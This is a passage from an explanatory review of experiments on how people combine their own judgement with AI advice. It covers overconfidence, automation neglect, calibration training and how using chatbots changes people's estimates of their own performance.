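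Agarwal and colleagues use the same logic. For each probability entered by people who worked without AI predictions, they calculate what share of the statements was true. This share measures how strong people's evidence was, regardless of how strong they believed it was. If 70% of the statements that people rate at 90% are true, their evidence justifies a probability of only 70%.

Next, the researchers estimate how strong people's evidence was when they did see the AI's probability. They adjust for people putting in less effort in this case, as measured by the time they took, whether they clicked the Google link and whether they reported using outside sources. Then, among statements to which the AI gave the same probability, they pair the strongest evidence for "true" with the highest final answer, the next strongest with the next highest, and so on. This lets them estimate the answer people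 give for any combination of their own evidence and the AI's probability.

People's answers can be compared with an ideal reasoner's. People are overconfident if their answers change more than the ideal reasoner's when their own evidence changes and the AI's probability stays the same. They show automation neglect if their answers change less than the ideal reasoner's when the AI's probability changes and their own evidence stays the same.

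Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence (overconfidence) and slightly too little to the AI (automation neglect). Correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correcting the neglect would raise it by 0.1, compared with the 2.2 points that an ideal reasoner would gain. Overconfidence therefore accounts for nearly all of the accuracy lost by under-responding to the AI.

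In the formula used for the radiologists, an ideal reasoner gives each source a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. In the example above, someone with those weights would put the chance of "true" at 56% and get the statement wrong. If they corrected only the weight on their own evidence, they would say 43% and get it right.

Participants' raw answers are consistent with this. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. The miscalibration was worst among participants who did not report using outside sources.

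Counting shared evidence twice did much less harm to the fact-checkers than to the radiologists. It mattered little because people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones), so treating the two as independent was nearly correct.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of these errors without relying on the estimate of people's private evidence. They trained a statistical model to classify statements from the AI's probability and the person's final answer. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people across both stages. Since people had access to everything the model used, at least 7.7% of their wrong classifications came from errors in updating. The true share could be higher, because a person may know more than a single probability conveys. The same calculation suggests that using software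 to combine people's judgements with the AI's would do no better than dividing the cases between people and the AI. But those judgements came from people who had already seen the AI's assessment, and people who had to check statements without it might have found more evidence.

The split between overconfidence and automation neglect is less certain than the under-response itself. Agarwal and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. It assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that the three measures of effort capture any effect of the AI on the quality of people's evidence. If people also read search results less carefully when the AI was confident, and their time and clicks did not reflect this, the estimates would be inaccurate.

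The radiologists seemed to show automation neglect instead. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments cannot settle this, because they differ in much more than expertise. For example, the fact-checkers, unlike the radiologists, learned the right answer after every statement. They remained overconfident despite this feedback and the money at stake.

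### Less effort when the AI looks confident

An AI's prediction can also make people gather less evidence. In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. In the second stage, people who saw the AI's probability used outside sources for 63% of statements and took 45 seconds on each, compared with 69% and 48 seconds without it.

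This could lead to error mirroring, because people look for evidence least when the AI is confident, even if it is wrong and they need to find evidence against it. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect on the quality of people's evidence was small. Seeing the AI's probability reduced the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as less than 25% likely to be true.

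An earlier experiment found a much larger effect on effort. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI can make a team worse. The more accurate the AI, the less a person gains by checking its advice, so they stop checking and its remaining errors get through. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and had 12 practice cases with feedback before the 32 that counted.

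Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds on each application, compared with 30 for those with the 75% AI and 20 for those with no AI. The gap between the two AI groups arose because recruiters with the worse AI took much longer, perhaps because they were checking its advice. The better AI did not make recruiters noticeably less careful than they would have been alone. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more about an applicant, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

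The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the 75% AI and about 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, the group with the worse AI did better by a borderline statistically significant margin. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the descriptions of the two AIs also differed in wording, such as whether the AI had performed "well" or "very well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

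Collins also points out a much larger loss. The 85% AI would have been right in 85% of cases on its own, but recruiters who used it were right in only 74%. He thinks they should have deferred to it more. Even recruiters told that their AI was right more than 99% of the time reached only about 85%. Recruiters lost far more by overriding good advice than by failing to check the AI's advice, just as the fact-checkers did when the AI was confident. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they overrated themselves or distrusted the AI. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones (11 points compared with 17), which would fit either explanation and could also be chance.

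### How overconfidence could cost accuracy twice

In the fact-checking experiment, overconfidence means giving one's own evidence too much weight. A person's confidence might also affect how much weight they give the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports some evidence of this. In its experiment, 377 people saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI then labeled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

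The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% after, still about ten points below the AI. They kept their original answer in 78.6% of cases.

In a survey at the end, participants rated their confidence in their initial answers. Those who were more confident had given the AI less weight, and those who thought the AI was more accurate had given it more. Kovach and colleagues therefore suggest that overconfidence may both distort a person's initial answer and make them hold on to it. They say this could explain why people who misjudged their own ability gained less from AI in an earlier experiment by the economist Andrew Caplin and colleagues, which used the same photographs.

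The two losses add up for the person who treats 70% reliable evidence as 90% reliable. They start at 90% for "true" when they should start at 70%. If they then give the AI's "false" its full weight, they end at 69% instead of the correct 37%. If their confidence also leads them to give the AI's answer only half its weight, they end at 82%.

The evidence for the second loss is only a correlation. People rated their confidence after finishing the task, and some of the confident participants may have been right to trust themselves, so the ratings do not measure overconfidence.

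Kovach and colleagues also estimate how much weight people gave each source, using a formula like the one for the radiologists. The AI's advice received a weight of 0.51 and people's initial answers 0.78, which would indicate automation neglect. But like the radiologists' uncorrected weights, these are calculated from people's stated probabilities taken at face value, so people could still have been giving their own evidence too much weight. The fact-checking analysis avoids this problem by first working out how informative people's evidence was.

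The formula also fits the data worse than any of the other main models that Kovach and colleagues compared, because it implies that people who are nearly certain will barely change their estimates. These participants changed theirs the most when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less (2.5% on average) raised it to an average of 32% when the AI said "Over 21". Given how often the AI was right, Bayes' rule would justify raising it to only about 7% if the AI's advice were independent of their own judgement. Participants who started between 40% and 50% raised their estimates by about 8 points, when the rule would justify about 24.

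By this standard, people gave the AI too little weight when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain, so a single figure for automation neglect is misleading. The large corrections may have been sensible if people who claimed near-certainty were often wrong. In the model with the lowest prediction error, people keep their answer if it fits the AI's advice and otherwise move part of the way towards a threshold, such as 68% for "Over 21".

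Not knowing how accurate the AI was does not seem to explain these patterns. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, both overall and for people over and under 21. This made their beliefs about the AI somewhat more accurate, but they revised their answers in much the same way as the other half.

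## How people's knowledge of their own accuracy affects their use of AI advice

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, but they did not try to correct it. In three other experiments, researchers compared people's beliefs about their accuracy with their performance, and in two they also tried to change those beliefs. People who know how accurate they are gain more from AI advice. It is less certain whether training can produce the same gain, because the training also gave people practice at the task.

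### Who gains most from AI advice

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) introduced the photograph task that Kovach and colleagues later adapted. Of the 732 participants in the original experiment, 239 never had AI advice, and the other 493 saw an AI's probability for half of the 160 photographs. The second group knew that the AI was calibrated and was better than the average person but not as good as the best. Neither group learned the right answers.

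Everyone judged the other 80 photographs alone, and Caplin and colleagues used those answers to measure each person's ability and calibration. Ability is the share of photographs the person classified correctly, and calibration here is how close their average confidence came to that share. Four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence across the whole sample exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

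AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of better calibration added 1.4 points to that gain. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points, while those with high ability and poor calibration gained about 3.

This makes sense because someone who knows they are bad at guessing ages has good reason to defer to an AI that outperforms 94% of people. But that knowledge can only bring them up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, they would also need to know which of their own answers to keep. This ability is called discrimination, and this measure of calibration doesn't capture it. In the experiment, 68% of the people who received AI advice still did worse than the AI alone.

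Caplin and colleagues also estimated how correcting everyone's beliefs would change the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker participants. Without AI, a person at the 75th percentile was 5.8 points more accurate than a person at the 25th. AI advice narrowed this gap to 3.9 points, a reduction of 34%. AI advice combined with perfect calibration would narrow it to 2.3 points, a reduction of 61%, because the weakest participants also tended to have the worst calibration. This last figure is a projection, since nobody's beliefs actually changed, and it assumes that people who learned their true accuracy would use the AI like people of equal ability who had always known it. The final version of the paper, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, appeared in *Management Science* in October 2025 with the same conclusions.

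The researchers randomly assigned who got AI advice, but they could not randomly assign calibration, so some other trait related to it might explain the result. Several checks make this less likely. The result barely changed when they controlled for scores on a short intelligence test, and it grew slightly, to 1.8 points, when they corrected for measurement error in ability and calibration. Among people who never had AI advice, those with better calibration were no more accurate on the second set of photographs than others of equal ability, so calibration does not simply identify people who try harder. It could still be correlated with a trait that matters only when advice is available, such as paying attention to the AI's numbers.

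### Confident errors and unconfident right answers

A person's average confidence cannot explain why they accept one piece of advice and reject another. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore sort individual answers into four groups, by whether the person's confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right or wrong. When the AI disagrees with the person on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right.

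| Person's first answer | Confidence | AI's answer | What the person will tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Wrong | Keep the right answer |
| Wrong | High | Right | Reject good advice |
| Right | Low | Wrong | Accept bad advice |
| Wrong | Low | Right | Accept good advice |

Underconfidence can lead people to repeat an AI's errors even when they judge its reliability correctly. Suppose a person's first answer is 80% likely to be right, and an AI that is 70% reliable disagrees. If the two answers rest on independent evidence, the odds in favour of the person's answer are 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, a probability of 63%, so they should keep it. But if they believe their answer is only 60% likely to be right, the odds become 3/2 × 3/7 = 9/14, a probability of 39%, and they switch, repeating the AI's error whenever it is wrong.

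A single unconfident right answer does not show that someone is miscalibrated. A person who is 60% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, yet Ma and colleagues would count all six as underconfident if 60% falls in the low range. To have fewer such cases, the person would need to be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

In the first study, 94 people used eight facts about a person in the United States, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, participants answered and stated their confidence, saw a simple statistical model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The model was right on 15 of the 20. When participants' first answers differed from the model's prediction, their final answers were wrong more often if they had been confident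 in a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. We would expect this if people keep answers they feel sure of and give up answers they doubt.

Ma and colleagues also found that people with higher calibration error had more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). These correlations are weaker evidence because of how reliance was measured. The over-reliance measure is the common one, which also counts errors people would have made alone, and under-reliance is its counterpart for cases where the AI is right. Together they count every mistake a person makes, so the correlations show only that people with worse calibration made more mistakes. Less able people could have had worse calibration and made more mistakes without one causing the other. The photograph experiment avoids this problem by comparing people of equal ability.

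In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. Correct advice raised accuracy by 14 points, from 70%, and wrong advice lowered it by 17 points, from 53%. The drop is clear error mirroring because the comparison group worked without AI. People whose confidence was one standard deviation higher relative to their accuracy gained 2.5 points less from correct advice. They also lost 1.9 points less to wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. So the evidence is fairly strong that overconfident people waste good advice, but not that underconfident people accept bad advice. Few participants were underconfident, so this comparison is mostly between people who overrated themselves a lot and people who overrated themselves a little.

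The later photograph experiment shows how people can keep a confident wrong answer even when they take the AI seriously. Kovach and colleagues found that when the AI contradicted people who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, their average estimate fell from 98% to 78%. This large revision still leaves "over 21" as the answer, whereas someone who starts at 55% needs to move only a little to change their answer. The 32 participants who never revised an estimate were no more skilled than the others. They were right 61.1% of the time before seeing the advice, compared with 61.8% for everyone else.

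People's confidence seems to matter in the same way when the advice comes from a language model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models changed people's minds 89% of the time in an experiment where people had little confidence in their first answer, and 44% of the time in another where they had a lot. The two experiments may have differed in other ways. People with little confidence also aren't necessarily underconfident, since those who know little about a question are right to doubt their answer.

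### Three ways to improve calibration

Ma and colleagues next tried to improve people's calibration. In their second study, 241 people predicted incomes without AI. Everyone completed ten ordinary cases and later 20 more. The groups differed in what they did before or during those 20.

| Group | Participants | Method | Calibration error compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | None | |
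| Arguing the opposite | 57 | Before stating their confidence, people named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they were wrong | Lower |
| Betting | 67 | People could stake up to ten coins on each answer | No significant difference |
| Feedback | 55 | People first did 20 extra cases and learned the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high or too low | Lower |

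The feedback group also saw a summary of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. The summary might show, for instance, that someone tended to be overconfident.

Betting may have failed because the stakes were so small. Two hundred coins were worth a dollar, so the largest bet, ten coins, was worth five cents. The bets also gave people no reason to work out exactly how confident they were. A right answer won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone more than 50% sure would earn the most on average by betting all ten.

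Arguing the opposite improved calibration, but participants found it more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. They did not find feedback as complex or demanding, though it takes longer and requires cases with known answers. People could not easily tell that they needed help. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and argue-the-opposite groups rated theirs.

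All three methods also made people more accurate than the control group when they worked without AI, even betting, which did not detectably improve calibration. Ma and colleagues suggest this happened because the methods made people think more carefully. The feedback group had also practised on 20 more cases with the answers provided. If these people later work better with an AI, it could therefore be because their own answers have improved, and not because they know better when to trust their own answers.

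### Whether feedback improved people's use of advice

In the third study, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the feedback training and 60 people none. Both groups then predicted incomes, this time seeing the model's answers and confidence. The trained group had a lower calibration error, less under-reliance and higher final accuracy, but its over-reliance did not change significantly.

Most of the improvement in accuracy may have come before the trained group saw any advice. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and their final answers were not significantly better. The trained group therefore beat the AI, but the study does not show that the team beat the person alone, which the strict standard for complementarity requires. People without training did not beat the AI either before or after seeing its advice.

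Better first answers could also explain the fall in under-reliance. Suppose an AI is right on 75 cases out of 100, and a person first gets 25 of those 75 wrong. If they switch to the AI's answer in 40% of the 25, they end with 15 errors, so their under-reliance is 15/75, or 20%. If practice then reduces their first errors on these cases from 25 to 15, and they still switch in 40% of them, they end with nine errors. Their under-reliance falls to 12%, although they use the advice as before.

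A better test is how often people end up right after initially disagreeing with the AI, because this depends less on their unaided skill. Training made no significant difference on this measure.

The training did change behaviour in one respect. When people disagreed with the model, those who had been trained more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the model. This is sensible, but it works only when the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Trained people made fewer errors than untrained people when the model was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and more errors when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a well-calibrated model's confidence is often misleading in this way. In the 20 cases that Ma and colleagues chose for the first study, the model was right on six of its ten low-confidence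 predictions and wrong on one of its ten high-confidence predictions, so its confidence was misleading in seven cases.

One reason over-reliance did not fall may be that a person who has learned to compare confidence levels will still accept a wrong answer if the AI is surer of it than they are of the right one. Ma and colleagues also point out that the training improved calibration only modestly, and that people have other reasons for relying on an AI, such as a general tendency to trust it.

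### A tutorial that seemed to harm people who underrated themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a different kind of training, a short tutorial meant to show people that they were less capable than they thought. The 249 participants answered two rounds of six logic questions, each with four options. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right on four questions in each round. After each round, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

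In the study by He and colleagues, everyone answered four more questions between the rounds. Half of the participants got the tutorial at this point, which gave them the right answers and explained any mistakes they had made. Some participants also saw highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI's answer, but these highlights made no significant difference.

The first round shows how people used the AI before any tutorial.

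| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. The third column supports this, but the last column does not fit. If overconfident people relied too little on AI, they should have been the most likely to keep their right answers, but here they were the least likely.

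The researchers grouped people by subtracting each person's actual score from their estimate, and this method could produce much of the pattern. If everyone guessed that they got four questions right, those who scored three or less would be classed as overestimating and those who scored five or six as underestimating. The overestimators would be less accurate because low scores put them in that group. They would also seem worse at using advice, because using it badly is one way to get a low score. Poor use of advice could therefore have caused the overestimates, rather than resulted from them.

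The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate. Among the 87 participants who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the accuracy of their answers rose for some and fell for others.

| Before the tutorial | People | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 2 | Switched to the AI when they disagreed, round 1 | Switched to the AI when they disagreed, round 2 |
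|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated their score | 50 | 46% | 51% | 31% | 36% |
| Underestimated their score | 37 | 73% | 55% | 47% | 48% |

The people who had underestimated themselves therefore did worse, losing 18 points. Those who had overestimated themselves gained five points, but this could be due to chance. They became better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but these improvements were not significant after He and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses.

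After the tutorial, when people who had underrated themselves disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about as often as before, but more often when they should have kept their own. This does not fit the researchers' suggestion that the tutorial showed these people that they were good at the task and that the AI made mistakes, which made them overconfident or reluctant to use the AI. Either effect should have led them to side with the AI less often.

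Regression to the mean, which also complicated the radiology results, is a simpler explanation. People who score 73% on six questions have probably been lucky, and those who score 46% unlucky. Both groups should therefore move towards the average for all participants (57% over the two rounds) in the second round, and both did. If everyone had the same 57% chance on every question, scores over 12 questions would still have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points through luck alone, compared with the actual 16.

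Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who did not would avoid this problem. When He and colleagues made that comparison for all 249 participants, they found no significant effect on accuracy or on the use of advice. They think the benefit for one group cancelled out the harm to the other. But the figures for each group come only from people who had the tutorial, so they cannot show how much scores would have changed without it. The tutorial may have harmed people who underrated themselves, but probably by much less than 18 points.

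### Professionals, higher stakes and language models

All three experiments used online participants and low-stakes tasks. Ma and colleagues chose income prediction partly so that fear of responsibility would not affect how much people relied on the AI. A doctor who could harm a patient might think carefully without any training, so methods that work by making people think would help less. A doctor might also follow the AI to avoid blame, which better self-knowledge would not prevent.

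Martin's reanalysis of the radiology experiment is the closest test with professionals, and it linked better calibration to a slightly larger gain from AI. As in the photograph experiment, less accurate radiologists also gained more once he took calibration into account. But the link with calibration was weakest, at 0.15 points and indistinguishable from zero, among the 33 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI in separate sessions, which is one of the cleaner comparisons. It was largest, at 0.81 points, among the 35 whose gain may have come partly from a second look at the X-ray. The evidence is also not fully independent of the photograph experiments, because Martin helped run both.

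In *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a statement from INFORMS, the publisher of *Management Science*, Martin calls calibration a skill and says that training it could significantly increase the benefits of AI. His experiment with Caplin did not test this claim. An earlier study by Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev, which Caplin and colleagues cite, found that feedback reduced the bias in people's confidence but did not make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This suggests that such training could teach weak performers to defer to a better AI but would not help them find the cases where they should overrule it.

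Studies with language models have not yet settled whether the training helps. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes calibrating self-confidence as relatively underexplored and the methods that Ma and colleagues tested as insufficient on their own. Both that paper and *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that advice from a language model raises people's self-confidence. People who learn their true accuracy before using a chatbot may therefore become overconfident again as they use it.

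The 2026 experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gave people feedback about language models instead of about themselves. Some participants learned that a model had argued for a false position four times in a row. Among people who were very confident in their first answer, that model then changed their minds 21% of the time, compared with 44% for models they had no feedback about. This feedback affected reliance more than the accuracy figures that Kovach and colleagues gave their participants did, perhaps because people saw the model fail repeatedly instead of reading a percentage. But in the experiment where people had little confidence in their first answer, a model with the same record still persuaded them 61% of the time.

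## How using a chatbot changes people's estimates of their own performance

People who solve logic problems with ChatGPT score higher than people who work alone, but they overestimate their scores by about as much. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) showed this in two experiments, reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. The final version appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Participants judged how well they had done with the chatbot's help, so their estimates depended on how good they thought both they and the chatbot were.

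### Logic problems solved with ChatGPT

In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. A chat window beside each problem connected them to GPT-4o, and they had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Everyone used AI, so the researchers compared their scores with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems unaided in an earlier study and averaged 9.5 correct answers.

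The second experiment had its own unaided group. The researchers also promised everyone a 50 pence bonus for an estimate close to their real score.

| Group | People | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

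ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. People did much better with ChatGPT than without it, but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, so they met only the weaker standard for complementarity.

In the second experiment, ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so it did not make them overestimate more. They seem to have had a fair idea of how much it helped, but added that help to an inflated view of what they could do alone. In the first experiment, people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about twice as much as people in the earlier unaided study, but the second experiment is the better comparison because both groups took part under the same conditions. Its weakness is that the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the unaided group and only 5 of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

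Participants also overrated ChatGPT. After the first experiment, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems by itself, four more than it did (a few impossible answers above 20 probably inflate this figure slightly). They guessed that they would have solved 11.6 without it. Someone with these beliefs is right to rank ChatGPT above themselves, but has little reason to look for the six or so problems it gets wrong. Few participants seem to have found these errors, since 136 of the 246 scored 14, 15 or 16 and nobody scored higher. We would expect such scores if most people copied ChatGPT's answers, including its errors, but the experiment cannot establish that they did without each person's unaided answers.

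To correct ChatGPT, people need to be able to tell which answers are wrong. In the second experiment, their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, whether they used ChatGPT (AUC 0.62) or not (AUC 0.61); an AUC of 0.5 is chance. Using ChatGPT made people eight to ten points more confident on a 100-point scale, in both their right and wrong answers.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

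In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Across their tests of logic, grammar and humour, the bottom quarter of participants scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack the skills cannot tell that their own answers are poor.

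Critics reply that the pattern can appear even if weak performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. As in the tutorial experiment by He and colleagues, if everyone guessed the same score, the lowest scorers would overestimate themselves the most, even though nobody knew anything about their own performance. Real estimates do track scores to some extent, but when the link is weak, regression to the mean has a similar effect. If most people also think they are better than average, low scorers will look badly overconfident and high scorers roughly accurate. Most researchers accept that this explains part of the pattern but disagree about how much.

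Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to separate a general tendency to overestimate from a particular weakness of low performers. It gives each person a skill level *θ* and assumes that

$$\text{actual share right}=\Phi(\theta),\qquad \text{estimated share right}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias *b* is how much a group overrates its skill, and the noise *σ* is how poorly its estimates track skill. If *σ* is 1, everyone overrates their skill by the same *b*. If *σ* is higher, estimates bunch together and the weakest performers overrate themselves most. The researchers count a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if *σ* is above 1 and *b* is positive.

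For people without AI, *σ* was 1.78 in the earlier study and 1.53 in the second experiment. For people with ChatGPT, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1. The researchers conclude that using AI eliminated the Dunning-Kruger effect. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

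That is true only on the model's scale of skill. In the first experiment, the weaker performers still overestimated their performance by more points.

| Actual score with ChatGPT | People | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less (10.8 on average) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a person who scores 16 out of 20 cannot overestimate by more than four points. With the second experiment's values, the formula predicts that without AI, a person who scores 6 would overestimate by 5.2 points and a person who scores 14 by 2.0. With ChatGPT, the figures would be 4.7 and 2.9, so the gap between weak and strong performers would shrink from 3.2 points to 1.8.

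ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike, which left fewer differences for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how well they were doing.

People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments, but did not score any better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence for this is thin, because the correlations account for about 4% of the variation between people and participants rated their own knowledge of AI. Someone who overrates themselves in general would appear both more knowledgeable and more overconfident.

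### Why one exchange with a chatbot gives few cues

A person who solves a logic problem alone notices when it is going badly. They reread the question, waver between two options, or find that their first idea contradicts the text. These signs of error are imperfect but useful. Someone who pastes the problem into a chatbot gets a fluent answer within seconds, whether it is right or wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves.

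A second or third message could restore some of these cues. A different answer to the same question, or a weak explanation of why another option is wrong, would show the person that the first answer was unreliable. According to HIIT, most participants rarely sent more than one message per question. In the first experiment, 59% described an approach the researchers classed as highly trusting, such as pasting in questions and accepting the answers. Welsch thinks that requiring several prompts might improve people's self-monitoring, but the experiments did not test this. AUCs were nearly identical with and without ChatGPT, which suggests that people did not lose much by giving up their usual cues, at least on problems this hard.

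Showing people more of the AI's reasoning does not seem to help. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten similar problems with newer models, which got five of the ten right on their own. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The first two groups scored about 6.2 and 6.1 and overestimated their scores by 1.7 and 2.0 points. The third scored 5.5 and overestimated by 2.4, but it also used a different model, so the longer text may not be the whole reason it did worse. All three groups beat the AI alone, but nobody worked unaided, so the experiment cannot show whether they met the strict standard.

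People who use AI can underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, every group underestimated its score on a final test, by 0.9 questions without AI and by 0.5 to 0.7 in the AI groups, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend on which parts of a task they hand over. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people different kinds of support on diagnostic tasks. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident, and those who worked unaided were the best calibrated.

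### Confidence that follows the AI's

Seeing an AI's confidence may also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people did the income-prediction task that Ma and colleagues used. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. On the middle 40, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. People's own predictions were right 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change noticeably over the three stages.

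The AI's role varied between participants. Some received its advice and made the final decision themselves. For others, a rule picked whichever answer had the higher confidence, the person's or the AI's. The rest only watched the AI decide. In every case, people gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so any effect of the AI on that confidence had to carry over from earlier questions. Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

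Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much this gap narrowed from the first stage.

| Participants | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The AI's role made no detectable difference. Even people who only watched it moved towards its level of confidence.

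Moving closer to the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation was close to zero in the later stages, but the change is small enough that it could be chance.

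The experiment does not fully establish that people were following the AI. No group did all three stages without the AI, and no group saw an AI with a different level of confidence. Most participants started below 80%, so practice alone could also have brought them closer to the AI's level by making them more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started above the AI's level came down, but regression to the mean could explain part of that. A better test would randomly assign people to one of two equally accurate AIs, one that usually states 60% confidence and one that usually states 90%.

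### What this does to a comparison of confidence

If people's confidence does follow the AI's, comparing the two becomes a poor way to decide whose answer to use. Suppose a person answers 50 familiar questions, on which they are right 90% of the time, and 50 unfamiliar ones, on which they are right 60% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds and reports 80% confidence. If the person's confidence is accurate, choosing the more confident answer means using the person's on the familiar questions and the AI's on the unfamiliar ones. The team gets 45 + 40 = 85 right, five more than the AI alone.

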